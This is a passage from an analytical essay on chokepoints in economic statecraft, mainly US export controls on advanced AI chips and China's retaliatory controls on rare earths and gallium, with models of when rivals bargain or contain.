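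The harm from a broken cable depends on how many other cables serve the same place. In November 2024 a cable between Finland and Germany broke, and a repair ship fixed it within two weeks while other lines carried the traffic. In February 2023 both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands broke within days of each other. Taiwan's authorities blamed Chinese vessels but did not say the damage was deliberate. The islands' roughly 14,000 residents had very poor internet service for about 50 days.

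Intentional damage to cables is difficult to prove and to punish. Finland seized the tanker *Eagle S* after its anchor damaged a power cable and several data cables on Christmas Day 2024, and prosecutors charged three of the ship's officers. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case, finding that Finland had no jurisdiction because the damage had happened outside its territorial waters.

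## AI chips: from a security control to a bargaining counter

Very few states can stop the supply of advanced AI chips, whereas almost any state with a ship can break an undersea cable. Making the chips requires firms in several countries, and at most steps one to three firms supply nearly the whole world. Since 2018 the United States has cut buyers off at several of these steps, and it has increasingly demanded something in return for restoring access.

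### Who supplies what

Many recent disputes concern the H200, a processor that Nvidia began shipping in 2024. Nvidia's engineers design it with software that arranges its 80 billion transistors and checks that the layout will work. TSMC prints the design onto silicon in Taiwan, using ASML's machines and many American ones. Firms such as SK Hynix in South Korea supply high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked so they can feed data to the processor quickly. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package.

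| Input | Main suppliers | Approximate share of world supply | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | 90% | Taiwan |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | More than 85% | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, with SK Hynix at about half | South Korea, United States |
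| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 75% | United States, Germany |

These are industry estimates, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and analysts define the markets differently. Nvidia competes with AMD and with the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Those firms are American too, so competition among them does little to weaken Washington's control.

In *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, Esposito and Sergi (2026) describe manufacturing equipment as perhaps the most genuine chokepoint. Without ASML's best machines, China's SMIC has reportedly produced chips one generation beyond its usual limit, but at high cost and with many defects. The chokepoint is weaker for older machines. Dutch sales of advanced printing equipment to China doubled in 2023 and again in 2024.

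### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The US government can regulate Nvidia directly, but an H200 may never enter the United States. Suppose a Malaysian company with a parent in Beijing orders 1,000 of them, and a distributor plans to fly them straight from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur. The 25 percent test for American content that let ASML's machine through in 2018 might also let these chips through, since the silicon comes from Taiwan and the memory from South Korea.

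The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that firms make abroad with US technology. The version for advanced chips covers a foreign-made chip that exceeds certain performance limits if its maker relied on listed American software or technology, or if the plant's essential machines are products of that technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 with machines from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so the rule covers the chip however little American material it contains.

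The destination matters too. The version for advanced chips first covered shipments to China, then also shipments to other restricted countries and to companies headquartered in some of them. In January 2025 the government extended it to the whole world, and it kept that reach in its November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

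The distributor therefore needs a licence from the US government to send Taiwanese goods to Malaysia. If it ships without one, the United States can fine it or forbid American firms to supply it. TSMC also has reason to obey, because its plants depend on American suppliers for spare parts, software and maintenance, much as a foreign bank depends on its dollar accounts.

The rule also gives Washington leverage over allies. After 2022 BIS claimed authority over ASML's machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2019 the United States could only try to persuade the Dutch.

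A licence requirement does little if nobody knows who the real buyer is. In 2024 researchers took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found silicon made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that had ordered matching chips and denied any dealings with Huawei. Since January 2025 manufacturers have had to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to do so.

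### Owning chips and renting them

A ban on sales acts slowly because delivered chips keep working. Suppose a country's firms own 1 million AI chips, rent another 300,000 in data centres abroad and plan to buy 400,000 next year. Refusing export licences blocks the 400,000 purchases, but the million chips they own keep running until they wear out or fall too far behind newer chips. The owner of the rented chips can cut off access the same day, as SWIFT can with a bank.

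An owner who rents out chips also learns who the customers are and how much compute they use, whereas a seller learns little after delivery. Remote computing therefore offers both a panopticon and a chokepoint. For years Washington used neither, because BIS did not treat remote access to a cloud service as an export in itself (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

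### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred American firms from supplying it for seven years. The company depended on American chips, and within weeks it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

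President Trump then wrote that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. He called the case "reflective of the larger trade deal we are negotiating with China". Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors the department chose.

CSIS says that American officials historically never treated export controls as bargaining chips and adjusted them only when the threat or the technology changed. The ban on ZTE does not fit that account, though it penalized one firm rather than restricting a technology.

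Huawei's case lasted longer. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling American goods to the listed foreign parties without a licence. The department cited national security and an indictment over Huawei's business in Iran. Within days Trump said a trade deal might include Huawei, and after meeting Xi in June he said American firms could sell to it again. Officials then limited this to goods that posed no security risk.

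Huawei could still have TSMC make the chips it designed. In May 2020 the Commerce Department wrote a foreign direct product rule specifically for Huawei to stop this, and in August it widened the rule to cover nearly any chip made with American technology if Huawei was party to the deal. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30 percent in 2021, and much of the drop came from its phone business. Officials saw how far the United States could use its technology to control chip production in Taiwan.

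### October 2022 and the diffusion rule

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration replaced the company-by-company approach with a rule covering all of China. American and foreign firms now needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them, and they could expect a refusal. The government said it was concerned that China used such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, to "improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making" and to abuse human rights. Beijing replied that the real aim was to hold back China's technology.

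Beijing had some grounds for this. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Keeping a lead over a rival is an open-ended goal, unlike blocking a list of dangerous weapons projects. Washington expanded the controls in 2023 and 2024, partly because Nvidia had designed slower chips for China that stayed just inside the limits. By CSIS's count, it also added 264 Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2024, up from an average of 10 a year from 2014 to 2018, although many of the later additions had helped Russia get around sanctions.

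A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which set licensing terms for chip exports worldwide. Eighteen allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred. Most other countries had a national limit of 790 million in "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies the operations a chip can perform each second by the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equaled about 50,000 H200s by the end of 2027. Companies that met security standards could get more.

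The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful models, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Officials wanted to stop chips leaking to China and to keep dangerous capabilities in data centres with good security. Chip companies and several friendly governments protested. In May 2025, two days before firms had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, a process that took 18 months.

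### The June 2025 exchange

China responded to Trump's April 2025 tariffs by restricting rare earth exports. Washington retaliated in late May, when BIS sent letters telling the main suppliers of chip-design software that they now needed a licence to sell to China. Such letters let officials restrict one company's exports without publishing a rule. BIS used the same method to restrict exports of ethane, a gas used to make plastics. CSIS says ethane has no clear relevance to national security.

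In June China promised licences for rare earths. In exchange, the United States promised to lift the new curbs and to allow licensed exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to fit the 2023 limits. Early in July, about six weeks after the letters had gone out, the software companies announced that they could sell to China again, though nothing about Chinese chip design had changed in that time.

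The H20 is a clearer case because the government had given a security reason for restricting it. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July, after Nvidia said that licences were coming, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip". In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chip sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

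Lawyers questioned the payment because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids fees for handling licence applications. The payment also brought in little. China declined to buy the H20, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA can now sell its high-end AI chips*, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter ending that October.

A similar exchange began in late September, when BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List, closing an obvious loophole. China announced broad controls on rare earths two weeks later, and within about a month each side had suspended its measure for a year.

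### The H200 and the 25 percent

According to The National's *US to sell H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025), Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that "25 per cent" would go to the United States, though it was unclear at first what that figure meant. The H200 was then Nvidia's second-best chip, with more than six times the processing performance of the H20. The newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

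In January 2026, BIS changed its policy on chips sold to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, for chips up to roughly the level of the H200. An applicant must certify that the sale won't make American customers wait and that the buyer is not a military user. The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who log in remotely. An exporter's shipments of a model to China may not exceed half its shipments of that model to US customers, so if Nvidia has shipped a million H200s in the United States, it can send up to 500,000 to China.

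That cap rises with American demand, whereas a limit meant to contain a military danger would depend on what the buyer could do with the chips.

The 25 percent took the form of an import tariff, an odd choice for chips on their way from Taiwan to China. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains how the parts fit together:

- An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before export, so the chips have to enter the country.
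- Entry triggers the tariff, which covers only chips in narrow performance bands that match the H200 and one AMD model.
- Chips that stay for use in American data centres, research or industry are exempt.
- Importers can often reclaim duty on goods that they send abroad again, but not here.

The easier review applies only to direct exports from the United States, so a shipment straight from Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial. The resulting charge works like an export tax but is legally an import tax, based on a finding that chip imports threaten national security. Esposito and Sergi quote Trump as saying that America was getting a quarter of the chips, measured in dollars.

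Washington approved 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, as buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, but the Chinese government restricted the imports. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

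### Investment as a condition

Washington has also attached conditions to chip exports to friendly countries. In 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of as many as 35,000 Blackwell chips to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over ten years. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, treats the security conditions and the investment as parts of one bargain.

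A draft rule that leaked in early March 2026 would have applied such terms generally. According to Fudan's researchers, who drew on press reports, buyers anywhere in the world could have ordered fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips under an exemption, but probably only after detailed checks on their business history, funding and ownership. Larger orders would have needed prior approval. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make "matching investment" in American AI.

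Saif Khan, a former Biden official, agreed that the draft could help stop chips from leaking, but he thought its worldwide scope suggested that the administration wanted it for "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's views, and the administration withdrew it on 13 March. Three days later the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose complete packages of chips, models and applications for sale abroad. Buyers would depend on American suppliers for every layer, even without a formal condition.

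### Tightening again in 2026

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. The diffusion rule moved this requirement into its own worldwide licensing system (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026). When Commerce abandoned the rule and stopped enforcing that system, exporters could reasonably doubt whether the older requirement still applied.

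On 31 May 2026, BIS posted guidance saying that the licence requirement had been in force all along. A single anonymous industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips might have gone to Chinese subsidiaries in the meantime, according to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because a separate letter had already required it to get licences. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

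Chinese companies could still rent remote access to advanced chips. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to bring such access under export controls, and on 16 November the administration did so by regulation. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, or about 760 H200s, and linked data centres count as one.

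The rule also applies to chips delivered earlier. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This gives Washington something closer to the quick cut-off it has in banking. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that these data centres must also identify their end users, which will give Washington more information. Online shops and social networks can keep renting chips to recommend products and posts.

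Exporters now also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. American companies building there are exempt. The same document formally ended the diffusion rule.

Commerce did not write the rule issued in its name. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council in its press release, during a public quarrel over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist the company but Commerce had not. Trump said one side "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants a "blowup", and called both views acceptable, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

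Kate Koren, a former Commerce official and one of the CSIS analysts, thinks the Megaspeed affair weakened Nvidia's argument for selling to China and that policy is swinging towards tighter controls. But the rule may also be meant as leverage, since it came out as Trump left for a summit with Xi, and he has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before such meetings. The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the administration later suspends the rule in return for something, it will be repeating what it did with the rule on subsidiaries.

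### Which use fits each decision

| Decision | Stated ground | What changed hands | Use that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE ban and settlement, 2018 | Broken settlement over illegal exports | $1 billion, new board, goodwill in trade talks | Law enforcement, then bargaining |
| Huawei, 2019–20 | National security, Iran sanctions | Partial easing during trade talks, then none | Strategic, with a spell of bargaining |
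| October 2022 controls | Chinese weapons, military planning and human rights abuses | Nothing | Strategic |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025, dropped in May | Leakage to China, security of powerful models | More chips for data centres that met security standards | Strategic, with some safety |
| H20 ban, April 2025, reversed in July | Chinese supercomputers | Rare-earth licences, then 15% of revenue | Strategic, then bargaining |
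| Design-software letters, May 2025 | Risk of military use | Rare-earth licences | Bargaining |
| Rule on subsidiaries, September 2025 | Evasion of the Entity List | Suspension of Chinese mineral rules | Strategic, then bargaining |
| Gulf licences, 2025 | Trusted partners, American leadership in AI | Investment, removal of Huawei equipment | Bargaining and strategic |
| H200 sales, December 2025 to January 2026 | National security, American technology ecosystem | 25% tariff, better relations with China | Bargaining, with a strategic argument |
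| Draft worldwide rule, early 2026 | Not published | Investment in American AI, had it taken effect | Bargaining |
| Guidance on subsidiaries abroad, May 2026 | Existing law | Nothing | Strategic |
| Rule on overseas data centres, November 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, espionage | Nothing so far | Strategic |

The last column involves judgement, especially where officials had several motives. Bargaining is clearest where the government lifted a restriction even though the danger it had cited had not changed.

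None of the decisions was mainly about safety. The diffusion rule came closest because it rewarded good data-centre security, but it still classified buyers first by country. The dangers cited in November 2026 include weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which a safety control would also address, but the new licence requirement for data centres depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A French company with no safeguards could rent 10,000 chips in Germany without a licence, while a careful Chinese company could not.

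### Dependence or merchandise

Officials who favour sales describe them as a strategy for keeping China dependent. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States should sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Programmers write much AI software with CUDA, Nvidia's own set of tools, and have to rework it to run on another maker's chips. If Chinese firms keep buying Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will earn less money to improve its own chips. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) makes the same argument for the H200, quoting Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's view that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

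The idea has theoretical support in Clayton and colleagues' model, where a country seeking power may sell cheaply so that others don't build alternatives. But the terms of the H200 sales work against that aim. A 25 percent charge makes the American chip more expensive unless Nvidia absorbs it, and a cap on volume leaves the rest of the market to Huawei. Lutnick had also defended selling the H20 on the grounds that it was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, which did not justify selling the second-best five months later.

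Critics think the government treated security as something to sell. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". CSIS worries more that when Washington trades away a restriction it had called essential, allies will doubt the purpose of the next one and fear being left to enforce it alone. CSIS also found that the government had in effect paused new controls that might affect China because controls had become part of the October 2025 truce. The rule on overseas data centres came only in November 2026, more than a year after the truce, which supports the charge that the bargain limited what officials were willing to do about security.

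If the United States traded away security, it got little money for it. A 25 percent share of $2.4 billion in sales is $600 million, and the sales came to about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the same quarter. Trump's remarks suggest that he cared more about relations with Xi, which would make the truce the larger part of what the United States got in return.

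Beijing's policy complicates both sides of the argument. It had already told companies not to use American technology when Trump announced the H200 sales, according to Profit's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), so few of the chips that alarmed the critics arrived. Chinese leaders evidently agreed with Lutnick that buying the chips would create dependence, so they limited purchases.

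A government that wanted to keep a rival dependent would also do better to rent out chips than to sell them, because it could end a rental at any time. But in January 2026 the United States made it easier for Chinese firms to buy H200s, and in November it made it harder for them to rent computing power abroad. The rented machines did include Blackwells, which Chinese firms could not legally buy.

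## How targets answer with chokepoints of their own

On 24 November 2026, eight days after the United States moved to stop Chinese firms renting advanced chips abroad, China's commerce ministry extended a pause in its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America. The pause now runs to 27 January 2027. Without the extension, the ban would have resumed on 28 November, allowing Beijing to retaliate without announcing anything new, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). China has this option because it holds a counter-chokepoint, a chokepoint that the target of coercion controls and can use in reply.

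### Minerals and the disputed case of 2010

*Divide and Rule* (Evenett, 2026), a study of Chinese customs data, reports that China mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths and makes 93 percent of the magnets that contain them. China also produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (Hart and Funaiole, 2026) attributes this largely to state support that drove competitors out. The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year, which would cost under $2 billion even at the record price of April 2026, $1,850 a kilogram, so China would lose little revenue by withholding it.

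Many accounts date China's use of rare earths as leverage to September 2010, when Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had rammed two coast guard ships near disputed islands. Traders then reported that Chinese ports had stopped loading rare earths for Japan. ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* cites evidence that the stoppage was deliberate. An executive told the newspaper *Asahi* that customs officials had given instructions to halt exports until the 29th, and all 31 rare-earth traders that answered a Japanese government survey reported obstacles.

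China denied imposing an embargo. The French institute Ifri pointed out that Beijing had cut its export quota for the year by 40 percent and that exporters had nearly used it up, so shipments might have slowed anyway. *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan* also found no uniform fall in imports across Japanese ports. But trade figures can't settle the matter, because rare-earth shipments are irregular in ordinary times. Evenett found that China exported none of one category of metal in 23 of 62 months. The quota explains slow deliveries better than it explains the sudden changes in customs checks within days of the arrest. Some deliberate obstruction at the ports therefore seems likely, though nobody has produced an order from Beijing.

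Japan acted as if the threat was real. According to Seaman (2012), it bought 82 percent of its rare earths directly from China in 2010 and a smaller share by 2012. A Japanese state agency also invested $250 million in Lynas, an Australian mining company. Vekasi concludes that the episode worked against China's aims.

### The legal toolkit

In 2010 China could restrict exports through quotas and customs officers, but it had no general law for using exports as a weapon. The World Trade Organization ruled against the quotas in 2014, and China dropped them. China has justified its later controls on national security grounds, where trade rules give governments more leeway.

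Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, a paper from India's Takshashila Institution, sets out how the new system grew:

- In 2020 the commerce ministry created the unreliable entity list, for foreign firms that cut off Chinese partners without what Beijing considers a good reason. A listed firm can lose all trade with China. The list had fewer than 10 names in 2024 and more than 50 by mid-2025.
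- The Export Control Law, also from 2020, lets China restrict exports to protect its national interests or to retaliate. It can also cover foreign goods with controlled Chinese parts when a third country sells them on.
- Regulations on dual-use goods took effect on 1 December 2024. They cover about 700 items, and the ministry can add an unlisted one if it suspects a military use. Officials may refuse a licence without giving a reason.
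- Decrees issued in 2026 allow penalties for foreign firms that help enforce other countries' measures against China, and restrict investments abroad that would transfer controlled Chinese technology.

These laws can subject companies to conflicting demands from two governments. In a case that China's supreme court published in June 2026, a Singaporean shipping company had refused to deliver a cargo because of foreign sanctions on the sender. A Shanghai court ordered the company to pay compensation, even though Singaporean law governed the contract, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

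China can also hold up mergers between foreign companies that sell in its market. Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2018 because China was the only one of nine jurisdictions that had not cleared it. In 2025 Chinese regulators approved a merger involving Synopsys, the chip-design software firm, only after Washington lifted its curbs on such software.

Export licensing gives China information as well as the power to block sales. When it first required licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, exporters had to disclose how their customers would use the metals. Officials can learn from this which foreign factories depend on China, and for what. This is a panopticon effect, though a narrower one than SWIFT gave the United States, since it covers only buyers who go through licensing. China also limits what others can learn about it. One of the 2026 decrees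 punishes foreigners who gather information on supply chains inside the country, and the unreliable entity list includes TechInsights, the Canadian firm whose researchers take apart Huawei's chips.

### From licences to a truce

China approved most of the early applications to export gallium. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration tightened its chip controls and added 140 Chinese entities to its blacklist. The next day, in Announcement No. 46, China imposed controls specifically on the United States. It barred sales of dual-use goods to American military users and told officials to refuse sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, to any American buyer.

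On 4 April 2025, in reply to President Trump's tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing some of them, to any country. Some manufacturers had about a week's supply of magnets, according to Evenett. Suzuki stopped making one model in Japan, and Indian carmakers cut production. Kumar describes a global company whose American and German subsidiaries received approvals while its Indian ones kept waiting, although India had no part in the tariff dispute. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on technology policy, cites South Korean reports that China also wrote to tell manufacturers there not to sell equipment containing its heavy rare earths to American military contractors.

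The June 2025 exchange of rare-earth licences for chip-design software eased tensions until 29 September, when Washington extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China replied on 9 October with its broadest controls yet. They would have covered magnets made anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value. The usual American threshold is 25 percent. Officials were to refuse most military buyers and to examine case by case any sale for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Geopolitechs notes that the technical limits closely matched American ones, as did a clause extending the rules to subsidiaries. The measures also barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth producers without a licence.

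Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He and Xi met near Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed that both sides would suspend their latest measures for a year.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that cars need in large numbers. The United States blacklisted its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024, so the September rule on subsidiaries covered Nexperia too. On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over the company's decisions. It said it feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology out of Europe, and a Dutch court suspended him. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would probably have to leave if the company wanted an exemption from the coming rule. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

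On 4 October China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70 percent of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda halted a plant in Mexico. The Dutch government's authority over the head office did not extend to the Chinese factory. Supplies began to recover only after the Busan meeting, when China granted exemptions. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November, but the company's Dutch and Chinese arms were still fighting over control at the end of the year.

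### What the truce left in place

The White House said that China had agreed to the "de facto removal" of controls it had imposed since 2023. China's own notices were much narrower:

| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use sales to American military users, December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for all American buyers, December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
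| Licences for seven rare earths and magnets, April 2025 | In force |
| Rules on foreign-made goods and rare-earth technology, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

After the May 2026 summit, the White House stopped mentioning an end to China's rare earth export controls. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) interprets this as implicit acceptance of the licensing system.

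Evenett found that China's worldwide magnet exports from November 2025 to April 2026 were 25 percent above their average for the same six months in the four previous years. Shipments to the European Union were up 36 percent and those to Japan 50 percent, while those to the United States were down 9 percent. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths* reports a larger American fall of 22 percent over the year to April 2026, a period that includes the worst months of 2025. For rare earths as a whole, Newsroom America (2026) reports a CSIS estimate that American imports were still nearly 75 percent lower in November than before the restrictions.

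Gallium exports barely picked up either. AXT, an American company that makes gallium-based wafers in China, got permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for those in the United States. Hart and Funaiole consider four explanations: a backlog of applications, worry about military uses, help for Chinese chipmakers and a wish to keep leverage. They can't tell which is right. The ban on military buyers, which stayed in force, may be part of the reason.

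Evenett sees a "whiff" of divide and rule in these figures. Japan's case is less clear. In February 2026, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan angered Beijing, China barred exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese entities, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* (2026) describes China's 2026 restrictions on Japan as an attempt to deter support for Taiwan. Japan's total magnet imports still rose, which fits pressure on particular firms but not a general embargo.

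The truce didn't stop China from taking new measures against American companies. Seth (2026) reports in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* that China added 10 American companies to its export control list in June. In August, China tightened reviews of drone parts bound for the United States.

### Why controls become things to trade

A target without a chokepoint of its own can protest, but it has little to offer in exchange for relief. A target that has one can impose its own restriction and then offer to lift it. Suppose Washington values a chip control at 10 a year and puts the harm from a Chinese mineral ban at 25. If Beijing offers to lift the ban in return for an end to the control, Washington gains 15 by accepting. If the control were worth 40, Washington would refuse. Even if officials meant the first control to be permanent, it lasts only while its value exceeds the damage the other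 side can do.

This also gives both governments a reason to impose measures they care little about, so they have something to give up later. Geopolitechs quotes the Chinese commentator Hu Xijin, who said the September 2025 rule on subsidiaries was widely seen as new leverage for the coming talks. At Busan, Washington set aside that month-old rule, and most of the measures Beijing set aside had not yet taken effect. Both returned roughly to their early September positions, with the April licences still in force.

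The pressure to negotiate has limits. China has not negotiated an end to the ban on ASML's best machines or on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the November 2026 rule came out during the truce. China called the rule a breach of what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, but renewed the mineral pause anyway. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the two disputes apart while retaining "a re-escalation switch". The new pause lasts two months instead of a year, so Beijing will soon have to decide again whether to renew it.

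### Contain or accommodate

*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models when two rival powers would each rather hold the other back than trade concessions. In the model, the United States and China sell each other inputs, such as chips, and use them to make products, such as AI services, for the rest of the world. First, each power sets a tax or subsidy on the inputs it sells its rival. Then each threatens to cut other countries off from its products unless they pay or change whom they buy from. Some countries can use only one power's products, while "boundary" countries use both.

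Suppose a boundary country earns 100 using both powers' AI, 70 with American AI alone and 60 with Chinese AI alone. The United States can demand up to 40, the loss from going without American AI, and China can demand up to 30. If both demand the maximum, the country keeps 30. Suppose American chip controls then make Chinese AI worse, so that the country would earn 50 with it alone and 95 with both. The United States can then demand up to 45 and China up to 25, which leaves the country with 25. The United States gains from the controls if it loses less than 5 in chip sales per such country.

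If the two products do unrelated jobs, the country earns 130 with both, and America can demand 70. If Chinese AI were worse, worth only 50, the total would fall to 120, but America could still demand only 70. America gains no power by holding China back, so it does better to sell the chips. Clayton and colleagues call this accommodation. They conclude that containment is more likely when the rivals' products are close substitutes, and that a rival can help boundary countries by giving them an alternative.

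The model explains why Washington might restrict chips even without a military reason. It doesn't explain the truce, because the two powers in the model never threaten to cut each other off and don't negotiate. Countries in the model can also choose between suppliers, whereas Nexperia's customers needed both its European and its Chinese factories.

### Which weapon lasts longer

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that American chip controls will outlast China's hold on rare earths. High rare earth prices bring new mines and refineries into operation, as they did after 2010, and the separation methods are decades old and available outside China. Each time China restricts exports, political support for alternatives grows. Chip controls regain their force with each generation of chips, because the best American chips keep improving and sales of weaker ones keep Chinese firms dependent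 on American software.

Camba expected the lack of good substitutes to limit how far Beijing could restrict purchases of the H200, but within the year Beijing had held back most of them. Camba also says that a mineral ban hurts China's own manufacturers by raising prices at home. That happened with some rare earths in 2025, but gallium prices held steady inside China while they more than tripled outside it.

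New supply is also slow to arrive. Washington has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare earths, according to CSIS, yet American mines and plants met only a third of US demand in 2025. Heavy rare earths are the hardest to replace, as Camba accepts. Kumar adds that China can delay its competitors by keeping refining technology at home, holding prices down and granting relief to some countries so that they lose interest in a joint effort. In *The Rare Earth Pause*, Herndon predicted that China's threat would have lost much of its force by November 2026, but import figures show little sign of that so far.

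Camba may still be right about the 2030s, when several refineries in allied countries should be running. But longer-lasting leverage does not necessarily win a negotiation. A shortage of magnets stops car factories within weeks, whereas denying China new chips works slowly, so the United States feels the pressure first. Camba concedes that the rare-earth threat won China the suspension of the rule on subsidiaries. An early test of American progress comes on 1 January 2027, when the Pentagon's suppliers must stop using Chinese rare earths and magnets. CSIS doubted in 2026 that they could comply without much more production outside China.

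## Whether coercion makes other countries leave the network

Most countries have no equivalent of China's hold on rare earths, so they can't answer a cut-off with one of their own. Their main protection is to depend less on the network before a threat comes. In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues, every country protects itself this way and stops using the dominant network altogether.

### Why everyone leaves in the model

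In the model, banks in each country can use a global payment service, which one powerful country controls, and a home service, which only domestic banks use. Both services improve as more banks use them. Each government first decides how much to tax or subsidise each service, or whether to ban it. The powerful country then tells each foreign bank what it must pay or do to keep its access to the global service.

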